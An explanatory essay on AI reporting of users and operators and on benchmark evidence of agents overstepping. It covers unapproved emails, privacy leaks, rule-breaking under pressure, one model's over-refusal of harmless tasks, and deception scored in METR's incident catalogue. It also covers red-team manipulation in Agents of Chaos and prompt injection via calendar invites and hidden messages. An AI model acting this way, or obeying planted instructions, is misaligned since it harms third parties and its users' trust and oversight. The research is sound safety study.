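In most of the United States, an ordinary person who learns of a planned killing has no general legal duty to warn anyone, but members of some professions do. The best-known ruling on that duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

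The court held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens someone with violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else, depending on the circumstances. Most US states now require or allow therapists to act in such cases.

Supporters of reporting by AI can cite the Tarasoff court's reasoning that confidentiality should give way when someone else's life is at stake. A user may confess to an assistant what a patient would confess to a therapist, and may tell no one else. But the psychologist in that case did tell the police, and Tarasoff was still killed. He had also met his patient, knew the man's name and could consult colleagues, whereas an assistant may have only a few paragraphs of text from someone it can't identify.

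### What silence may have cost

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to the killer the previous June over concerns about violent activity. According to AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026), the company hadn't told the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack.

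Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Canadian police said they had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed firearms that they later returned. A referral from OpenAI might have made them look again, or they might have filed it without acting on it. But the police, unlike OpenAI, could have compared the conversations with what they already knew about the household.

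Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after weeks of intense conversations with Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini posed as his son's wife, sent him armed with knives to wait for a truck near Miami's airport, and coached him towards suicide. He also alleges that Google's systems never detected the risk of self-harm, escalated the conversations or brought in a human. These claims have not been proven in court. Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

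The complaint about the missing alert therefore mainly concerns Google's safeguards. Even if every allegation is true, the case is a poor argument for letting Gemini decide when to call the police, because Gemini would have had to recognise a delusion it was reinforcing. The case much better supports having a separate system that monitors the conversation and can bring in a person.

### Why an assistant may be a bad witness

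An agent in a drug company might read an email that says "destroy batch 14 before the inspector arrives" without knowing that the inspector had ordered its destruction. The man in the car park might be a character in a screenplay whose author didn't say it was fiction. A human employee would often know the context, or could ask a colleague.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training, discusses an agent that discovers its operator committing a massive fraud. Anthropic accepts that the case for intervening "seems compelling", but gives reasons for caution. Claude often can't tell whether there is an innocent explanation or whether somebody is already investigating, and it can't always check claims or take time to reflect. A chain of plausible steps can lead it to a harmful conclusion. And because many copies of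 Claude run at once, one reasoning error could produce the same false report in many places.

Anthropic also warns that someone may deliberately deceive Claude to trigger a harmful intervention. If people know that an agent reports crimes, they can use it against their enemies. An employee with a grudge could leave a forged memo in a folder that a rival's agent reads, and the accusation would reach the regulator from an apparently neutral source, without the forger having to sign anything. A regulator who telephoned a human informant might notice that the story didn't hold up.

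It is also unclear who would deal with such reports. Regulators expect a hotline report to come from a person who can answer questions, hand over documents and perhaps testify. An agent may have finished its session by the time an investigator reads its email, and its next session may have no record of the report. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, note that European Union law requires organisations to provide reporting channels and protects people who use them, but may not protect someone who delegates the reporting to software. It is also unsettled who is responsible when a machine makes a wrongful report.

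Finally, users who expect an assistant to inform on them may stop confiding in it. William Clark, a dissenting judge in the Tarasoff case, raised the same objection about therapy. He thought violent patients would avoid treatment or hide what mattered, and that the ruling would therefore increase violence. Some evidence supports his prediction. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states that introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%.

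That is one study, and states differ in many other ways that affect their murder rates. Its result also may not apply to chatbots. Therapy can make a violent patient less dangerous, so scaring him away obviously loses that benefit, while a chatbot that encourages a delusion may be worse than no conversation. But the objection is strong for the much larger number of people who have told nobody else about violent or suicidal thoughts they will never act on.

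### A very accurate detector can still be mostly wrong

The following figures are invented. People have 100 million conversations with an assistant, and 100 of these contain a real threat to someone's life. A detector catches 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations.

| | Real threat | No real threat |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 100,000 |
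| Not flagged | 1 | About 99,900,000 |

The probability that a flagged conversation contains a real threat is 99 divided by about 100,099, or roughly 0.1% (one in 1,011). Although the detector classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly, 99.9% of its alarms are false because harmless conversations outnumber real threats by a million to one. Even a tiny error rate among the harmless conversations produces far more alarms than the real threats do.

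To improve the detector enough that half its alarms were correct, the developer would have to cut the rate of false alarms about a thousandfold, to about one in a million. Catching every threat instead of 99% would add just one correct alarm. The developer would also struggle to confirm that the detector had reached that rate. Many people who write about killing someone never try to, and if the police intervene, nobody may ever find out whether the threat was real, so the labels in a test set can't be entirely reliable.

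Human review helps much more, but it takes a lot of people. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would need almost 17,000 hours. If the 100 million conversations took place in one day, that would take more than 2,000 reviewers working eight hours each. If they passed on 90% of the real threats and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 89 real threats and 1,000 false alarms would remain, so one in 12 would be real. A second review with the same accuracy would leave 80 real threats and 10 false alarms, which is accurate enough to report to the police.

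This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the errors as independent. The detector and both teams would be reading the same words, so a realistic piece of fiction that fooled the detector could easily fool the teams too. The review would also miss 20 of the 100 real threats, while the detector alone would miss one. And company employees would have read about 100,000 private conversations in which nobody was in danger.

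False alarms are a stronger argument against searching everyone's conversations for faint signs of violence than against acting on a plain declaration of intent, because a larger share of plain declarations are real. If one in ten users who named a victim, a weapon and a time meant it, the police would reasonably want to hear about all ten.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on the response it triggers. With the original detector, a response is worthwhile only if the good done by one correct alarm outweighs the harm done by about 1,010 mistaken ones. Showing a hotline number would probably pass that test, but sending armed officers to a thousand innocent people's homes would not, especially since each visit takes emergency staff away from other calls.

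### What developers tell their models

Anthropic wants Claude to have "a strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior". If Claude has serious doubts about a task, it should choose the most cautious response, such as raising its concerns or declining to continue. Ideally, it should do so before starting, because abandoning a task halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never beginning. Anthropic expects to give Claude more freedom as tools for checking facts and sharing context improve.

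The January 2026 edition allows independent action only where "the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high". The agent itself has to decide when the evidence is overwhelming, and it could be wrong. Anthropic invented all the evidence in the Zenavex test, yet a reasonable reader might have called it overwhelming.

Anthropic has also published a stricter wording, which says Claude should basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society hasn't set up support for the practice. The stricter wording is better for the present because it makes an agent less likely to reason its way into reporting, and a forged memo less likely to trigger a report. The drawback is that Claude will sometimes be right about a serious crime and do no more than refuse to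 help with it. Anthropic acknowledges that an exemplary human professional might do more.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), reaches a similar position by a different route. It lists an assistant that pursues the wrong objective as one of the main risks, and tells the assistant to follow the chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It also rules out acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. This makes the assistant's behaviour easier to predict, but if the developer who deployed an agent is committing fraud, that developer is also part of the chain of command the agent is told to follow.

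Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave either. In Anthropic's tests, models sometimes reported wrongdoing when their developer didn't intend it. A company that wants to be sure an agent won't write to a regulator still has to control the agent's outgoing mail.

Slavkovik and colleagues want a third arrangement, in which machines may report wrongdoing but only through an institution built for the purpose. In their formal definition, a report counts as protected whistleblowing if it meets all of these conditions:

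- It reveals something the agent had a duty to keep secret, and the agent had legitimate access to it.
- It makes a serious allegation against the organisation that built or deployed the agent.
- The allegation is coherent, and reliable evidence doesn't contradict it.
- It goes through an approved channel, starting with the organisation's own compliance staff. In urgent cases it can go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator.

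The institution then replaces the sender's identity with a pseudonym, restricts access to the evidence and opens an investigation.

This would give an agent somewhere to report and stop it from emailing journalists in bulk. The coherence check would catch careless forgeries but miss good ones, because a competent forger makes the documents consistent. The proposal also depends on companies building a channel for accusations against themselves. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that companies have reasons not to build one, including the expense and the risk that attackers would use it to extract confidential information.

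The paper deliberately excludes reports about users from this definition, partly to avoid what it calls "random snitching". Reports about users raise the question of when to break confidentiality, and the paper's examples range from a smart speaker that records the planning of a terrorist attack to a smart home that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The paper favours a very high degree of privacy in the home and asks governments to decide what household devices may report. That would be better than leaving each developer to choose, since a guest in someone's house can't be expected to know which company's rules apply.

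### When company staff call the police

A company can forbid its model to contact anyone and still report users itself. In August 2025, OpenAI described a process in which software flags users who seem to be planning to harm others and sends their conversations to human reviewers. If a reviewer finds an imminent threat to others, the company may report the user to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI said it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

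After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer the shooter's account to police if it discovered the account today. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company had made its threshold "more flexible", because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI said the change came "several months" before its letter of 26 February, but didn't answer when Global News asked for the date. The date matters because, if the change came before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violence and might have found this one in time.

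The shooter had also opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the police named her. A ban without a referral can therefore make matters worse. A dangerous person learns that the company has noticed them, and if they come back under another name, the company may not connect the new conversations with the old ones. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* quotes Solomon, Canada's AI minister, as saying he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

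In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. A few days later the company published a fuller account of its process, which Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff examine a flagged conversation alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They escalate a small number of cases for deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

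That standard is hard to interpret. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened about eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so if the account would now qualify, "imminent" must cover cases in which nobody can yet tell when an attack might happen. A standard that broad may be right, but it means reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, according to its post of 30 October. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company didn't break the figure down. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) adds that there is no baseline for comparison. A useful report would also give the number of conversations that staff reviewed and how often the police found a real danger. Without those numbers, 200 referrals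 could reflect careful selection or a system that misses most threats. OpenAI plans to begin publishing regular safety reports in early 2027.

Reporting works more smoothly for child sexual exploitation than for threats. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse imagery to the centre, which passes the reports to the police. Software can also recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, but assessing a threat means predicting what its author will do. A similar centre for threats would give services somewhere to send reports, but it wouldn't make those predictions more accurate.

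Outsiders still can't judge the decision OpenAI's staff made in June 2025. At the time of BetaKit's report, the company had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents. The province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in September, alleging that the company chose not to warn the police and, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), that it failed to deliver promised reforms. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that no court has tested these claims or ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company, and who is liable is a separate question.

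Referral by staff unavoidably reduces users' privacy, because somebody has to read their conversations. It also works only where a company can see those conversations. Anyone who wants to plan an attack unobserved can run an open model on their own computer instead.

### Cards, contacts and questions

Most troubling conversations don't call for the police at all, and developers have several milder responses to choose from.

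| Response | If the alarm is false | If the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the concern with the user | The user is briefly annoyed | The user may reconsider, or may hide their plans |
| Show a hotline card | The user ignores it | It helps only someone willing to use it |
| Alert a trusted contact | The user loses some privacy | A person who knows the user can check on them, if they see the alert in time |
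| End the conversation | The user loses a legitimate chat | The user gets no more help with a plan, but may go elsewhere |

A hotline card shows a crisis line's number inside the chat. In April 2026, Google announced a version for Gemini that lets the user contact a hotline with one tap. That is a sensible improvement for someone too distressed to search for a number, and the user still decides whether to call. But if Google's account of the Gavalas case is right, Gemini referred him to a hotline many times and he still died. A card also does little for the woman in the car park, because the person who sees it is the one threatening her.

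An assistant could alert a trusted contact instead of the authorities. OpenAI announced in April that adult ChatGPT users would soon be able to name someone to be notified when the user might need support. This avoids much of the privacy objection because the user agrees in advance and chooses the recipient. Unlike a police report, however, it requires the user to have someone to name, and the people at greatest risk may have nobody. A user may also name a partner who later becomes abusive.

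Teenagers don't have the same choice. Parents who have linked their account to their child's may receive an alert when software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI says it tells them only what they need to support their child. This is a reasonable compromise in most families, but it could endanger a teenager whose parent is causing the distress.

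Raising the concern with the user is the least drastic step and should usually come first. The user may explain that they are writing a screenplay, or that the regulator ordered the destruction of batch 14. But this can backfire when the user is the wrongdoer, because an executive who learns that an agent has noticed a fraud can delete the files or switch to an agent that asks fewer questions. An agent that works for a company should therefore be able to report concerns to someone other than its immediate user, such as a compliance officer the company has named beforehand.

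OpenAI is also working on ways for ChatGPT to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, according to Bot Mutiny. This may prevent the software from feeding an obsession, as Gavalas's father says Gemini did. But the person might otherwise have talked about their plans or accepted help, and a human reviewer will learn nothing more from the conversation once it ends. Ending a conversation therefore makes more sense after someone has reviewed it.

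For now, an assistant shouldn't contact the police or a regulator unless someone with the authority to arrange it has done so beforehand. If a user with epilepsy tells an assistant to call an ambulance when they stop answering, the assistant is carrying out a request when it calls. Trained staff are better placed to decide what to do about threats against other people because they can weigh the whole conversation, consult a colleague and answer the police's questions. They also have to be quick. If the man writes his message at half past ten, a reviewer has 30 minutes to read it, work out which hospital he means and reach the local police.

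## How often do assistants take unwanted actions in tests, and can outsiders cause them?

Users' complaints can't show how often assistants overstep, because nobody knows how many ordinary messages assistants send for each one that draws a complaint. In an experiment, researchers decide what the user wants, record everything the agent does and can repeat the task many times. In experiments published in September and October 2026, agents exceeded their instructions in about a fifth of tasks modelled on known failures, and three current models contacted people without approval in about a third or more of the runs that gave them a reason to. Outsiders can also cause such actions by planting instructions, though in one comparison ordinary pressures caused more of them.

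### Counting harmful actions without harming anyone

Researchers can't test agents on real contacts, so they build simulated environments. Some use an Android emulator, which is software that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer, and fill it with invented contacts, photos and bank accounts. When the agent presses "send", the message is saved to a database and reaches no one. A program then checks the state of the phone and the list of actions, so it can detect a sent message even if the agent denies sending one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) places a gateway in front of a fictional company's systems to record and block every change the agent attempts.

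ToolEmu, an influential test from 2023, used a second language model to simulate the agent's apps. When the agent tried to send an email, this model made up the email software's response, so researchers could add a tool just by describing it. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) instead built businesses with their own websites, inboxes and phone lines, partly because text planted to fool the agent can also fool the model simulating the tools.

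Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes a few promotional emails before giving her the list. It would pass a test that looks for damage, because Emily lost nothing important, but Zhang and colleagues would fail it because she only asked for suggestions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a much narrower definition of failure, counting only coordinated steps towards a harmful outcome and excluding general mistakes. Accidentally texting the wrong person wouldn't count, even though that person would still receive the message.

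### Agents on phones

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 250 tasks on emulated Android phones, and later added newer models such as GPT-5. Half of the 200 everyday tasks were risky. In one pair of tasks, the user asks the agent to share a picture, which is harmless in one task and shows credit card details in the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 60% of the risky tasks and refused or asked for consent in 31%. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, refused more of the risky tasks (67%), but it also refused 73% of the harmless ones and completed only 3% of them.

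Lee, Hahm and colleagues also showed models the risky content by itself and asked about it. GPT-4o recognised the danger in 92% of cases but dealt with it in only 36% when acting as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well in both settings. In one example from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused an explicit request for a harmful action but went along when the instruction was innocent and the harm became apparent only during the work. The false murder tip in Philadelphia probably came about in a similar way.

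An agent can also avoid harm because it isn't capable enough to cause any. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on 700 risky moments from real phone sessions in more than 130 apps, such as a subscription page that appears when the user only wanted to download a song. They asked each agent for its next action and sorted the answers into three groups. The figures below leave out 16 moments that software couldn't score reliably.

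| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM chose the unsafe action slightly less often than Gemini, but mostly because it tapped in the wrong place or did something else irrelevant. If its developers made its taps more accurate without improving its judgement, it would probably do more harm. The scores combine payments, permissions and messages, so they don't measure how often someone other than the user would have been harmed.

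### Doing more than the user asked

Zhang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks. They ran each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and basic instructions), for a total of 6,864 runs. Every task could be completed in a permitted way, but the forbidden action was also technically possible. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

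Agents did something outside their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate for any combination of model, reasoning effort and harness was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. More reasoning made no overall difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may well have prevented some oversteps, but agents may also be more likely to ask when the limits are obvious.

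Zhang and colleagues built their test by producing 242 variations on 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the tasks concentrate on situations known to cause trouble. Most everyday requests are much less likely to lead an agent to overstep. The results don't support the paper's claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. However, the researchers checked only for oversteps they had listed in advance, so they will have missed others.

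Sometimes an explicit rule applies, but the user never mentions it. For example, a company's sales staff may keep a list of people who have asked not to be contacted, and an agent told to email all customers has to find that list and respect it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes 97 such conflicts in seven fictional organisations, 14 of them about messages that needed approval or had to exclude certain people. In every case, the agent could fully complete its task only by breaking the rule, and it had nobody to ask.

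Twelve open models broke a rule in 4.7% of runs on average when the user stated it, and in 32.2% when the same rule was in an internal document. When the researchers told the agents to see the task through and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early, the two rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Under this pressure, the agent had already seen the text of the rule in 98.3% of violations of document rules. In 89% of a sample of those runs, it had written the rule down before breaking it.

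This is a problem for people on a do-not-contact list, who rely on a document for protection. The rule's position mattered least for outside communication, but the difference was still large, at 17 percentage points without the pressure to finish. Anthropic blamed "persistence" for most of the misbehaviour in its own web tests, and these results support that explanation. Developers want agents that don't give up, but encouraging agents to persist also makes them more likely to break a rule.

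GLM 5.3 had the worst single result in Zhang and colleagues' test but the best in this one, breaking 1.0% of document rules even under pressure. The two teams used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. GLM 5.3 may also be better at obeying rules it has read than at noticing unwritten limits.

### Emails that nobody approved

Olieslagers and colleagues come closest to measuring the problem that users have complained about. In their test, the user hints at sending a message without authorising it, for example by saying "see what Dana thinks" about an unfinished draft, and the agent should ask first. Each task has a matching version in which the user says yes and the agent must send the message, so an agent can't score well by never writing to anyone.

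| System | Contacted someone without approval | Revealed private details | Clear harms, all traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 55% | 38% | 34 of 175 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 26% | 27 of 169 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 18% | 15 of 174 runs |
| Fo | 7% | 9% | 0 of 172 runs |

The first three systems are models with a one-sentence instruction to act for their user. Fo is a finished assistant from Wajo AI, the company that ran the test. Because Wajo designed both Fo and the traps, Fo's good result needs independent confirmation. Wajo has less reason to exaggerate the differences among the other three.

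The unapproved messages went to plausible recipients, and a new human assistant might have made the same mistakes. One agent wrote to a landlord the user was only complaining about. Another emailed a moving company at the request of a building manager in the conversation, who had no authority over the agent.

The last column shows how much the results depend on the definition of harm. Automatic checks and AI graders flagged 163 violations by the three basic models. The researchers read them all and considered 76 to be clear harms, so the automatic count alone would make the models look about twice as harmful. The other 87 were debatable, errors by the graders or faults in the test itself.

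### Private facts in ordinary messages

An agent can send an approved message to the right person and still do harm by including personal information the message doesn't need. Tests of this problem usually rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that when someone shares information, the norms of that setting still apply if it is passed on. An agent can't solve the problem by removing every personal detail, because a courier needs the home address on a delivery form. But it should leave that address out of a group conversation about a birthday dinner.

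Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, applied this idea to agents that write emails and social media posts. They examined the agent's final message because a model that can state the norm may still break it when it acts. In one example, the agent finds a lunch with a recruiter in the user's information and reveals it. According to *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), later tests have extended the method to long-term memory, office documents and agents that operate a computer screen.

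Memory makes such leaks harder to foresee because the user may have mentioned the fact months earlier. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a trial in which Gemini sent emails after learning personal facts in other conversations. It leaked 71% of the facts at least once, and its overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The disclosures included emergency treatment after a miscarriage, heavy drinking with blackouts and a family's rejection of someone who had come out as gay. Gemini leaked only 10% of identifiers. Perhaps a model can more easily recognise that an identity number is private than that a medical history doesn't belong in a particular email. The trial was a proof of concept with one assistant, so the percentages may not apply to other settings.

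Those facts were about the user, but an agent can also expose facts about other people. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), someone in human resources asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The agent finds the candidate's background check and passes it to the hiring manager, who didn't need it. The candidate could lose the job because of this and never learn why. Olieslagers and colleagues also saw agents put a relative's diagnosis into messages that others would read.

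### Incidents that companies and testers have disclosed

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, quoted by NDTV, describes "rare instances" in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without authorisation "to complete tasks". In coding and screen-operating work, the model sometimes acted too readily and took risky actions without asking. The phrase "to complete tasks" suggests excess initiative more than a misread request, which fits the findings on persistence. This is stronger evidence than a user's screenshot because Anthropic had an incentive to prefer a better result. But "rare" could mean one email in a thousand tasks or one in a million, and NDTV doesn't say who received the emails.

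METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a public catalogue of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far (a different set from Zhang and colleagues' 44 cases). Each one receives two scores:

- Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the task.
- Deception measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

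Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. An AI grader then places each incident within its tier.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. Monitoring would help a company find out what its agent had done, but only after any email had reached its recipient.

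The scores measure how hard an agent is to control, so they are a poor measure of harm to third parties. An agent that deliberately gets around a restriction on its own computer may score higher than one that sends a cruel message to a stranger. The catalogue also leaves out honest misunderstandings. The text in the South Korean case wouldn't qualify if Gemini really mistook an angry refusal for approval, because it would have thought it was doing what the user wanted.

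The number of entries per company does not show whose agents behave worst, because a company that published nothing about its agents' behaviour would look better. Of the 44 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's published safety documents, 18 from METR's own tests, three from an OpenAI post and two from companies that remain anonymous.

### *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents among real people, a less controlled setting than a benchmark. They put six OpenClaw agents on Discord, a group chat service, and gave each its own computer, memory and email account. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Most agent actions began with a human request.

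Some of the unwanted actions happened without an attacker. An agent called Ash published an account of its first week of writing emails, and named six researchers in it without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the post had already been public.

The team also saw two of the possible causes of the 500 messages in Chris Boyd's case. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same emails because nobody had told it when to stop. Another agent, Flux, mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began a conversation with the supposed copy. It took about six minutes to work out what had happened. Both faults can therefore occur in the software Boyd was using, though neither episode proves what went wrong on his computer.

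Other researchers tried to manipulate the agents. One complained to Ash about a lost email, blamed the agent for a breach of privacy and said time was running out. Ash then gave him a list of 124 emails with the senders' addresses and subject lines, followed by the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him, all without the senders' consent.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory. He could still edit the document, and he added a list of banned members with invented offences. Ash enforced the bans and removed real people, including one of the researchers. He also added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one of these days, Ash sent another agent manipulative emails to get it to shut down. Ash refused such instructions about half the time. When it did, the researcher reworded them,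 sometimes using Ash's stated reasons for refusing, until it complied.

The most alarming message went out after the two weeks had ended. A researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm him and all Jews. Ash emailed the warning to everyone on its contact list and to others outside it, and within minutes several recipients were asking what was going on. The name means "Haman the wicked", after the villain in the biblical Book of Esther, so the email didn't defame a living person, but it might have if the researcher had used a real person's name.

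To impersonate the owner, she only had to copy the owner's display name and open a new private chat. Ash had detected the same trick in an existing channel by checking the account's permanent ID, but it didn't make that check in the new chat.

The agents also resisted many attacks. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when a researcher called it a harmless exercise, and one agent rejected more than 14 versions of a fake system command. Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to estimate how often agents fail, and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave the agents unusually broad access and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Their study shows these harms can happen, but a careful owner could have prevented several of them.

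### How outsiders give an assistant orders

The altered constitution was a prompt injection, because Ash followed instructions from a document that an outsider controlled. Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads for the task as one stream of text. Developers can label parts of this text and train the model to treat some as less trustworthy, but the model still has to determine which words are instructions.

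In 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that outsiders can cause Gemini to take unwanted actions. They put instructions in a calendar invitation, which almost anyone who knows the user's email address can send. When the user later asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation and could follow the instructions, for example by deleting events or controlling devices in the user's home.

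The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks. This figure reflects how serious they judged the threats to be, not how often attacks succeeded. Google added protections after the researchers reported the flaws. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

Securing one source that an assistant reads doesn't secure the others, and each new source gives strangers another possible place to leave instructions. In September 2025, the security company Tenable disclosed three more weaknesses in Gemini products, since patched, that could have let attackers extract a user's location and saved information, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks*. The crafted notifications that could steer Gemini's voice assistant followed in 2026.

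Older models were easy to manipulate. In *MobileSafetyBench*, Lee, Hahm and colleagues hid simple commands in text messages and social media posts. GPT-4o resisted the attack in 3 of 50 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 15. In one task, the user asked the agent to review a text message, and the agent followed the command hidden in it and sold the user's shares.

Current models do better. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks in which either a planted instruction or an ordinary pressure pushed the agent to overstep. With planted instructions, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs, and the rate ranged from 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 24.9% for GLM 5.3. These tasks differ from the emulated-phone tasks, so the figures don't measure exactly how much models have improved.

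Ordinary pressures produced a higher rate of unwanted actions than attacks did, at 23.5%, and this was true for all four models. Developers have probably trained their models to look out for suspicious commands, but a helpful extra email doesn't look suspicious. This supports giving misjudged requests at least as much attention as attacks.

Attackers could still be a greater danger than misunderstandings. The planted instructions in this test were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails, as the researcher did with Ash's constitution. Attackers can also send the same message to many assistants with little effort. If a planted instruction worked in only 1 of 100 attempts on average, and each attempt was independent, an attacker who sent it to 100 assistants would have a 63% chance of steering at least one. Attackers can also choose what harm to cause. A misunderstanding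 usually produces an awkward text, but someone who controls an assistant can make it ask the user's relatives for money.

### From a test score to daily life

These scores can't be turned into a rate of unwanted actions without knowing how often tempting situations arise, which no benchmark measures. Suppose an assistant writes to someone without approval in 35% of tempting situations, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Wajo's test, and its user gives it ten tasks a day. It will send an unapproved message about once every nine months if one task in 1,000 is tempting, but about every six days if one in 20 is.

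How often a model oversteps also depends on the product around it. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of Zhang and colleagues' runs in one harness and 18.9% in another, and a phone assistant that shows a draft before sending it would behave differently from both. The simulated users also know what they want and answer the agent's questions consistently, whereas a real user may be asleep or may press "yes" without reading.

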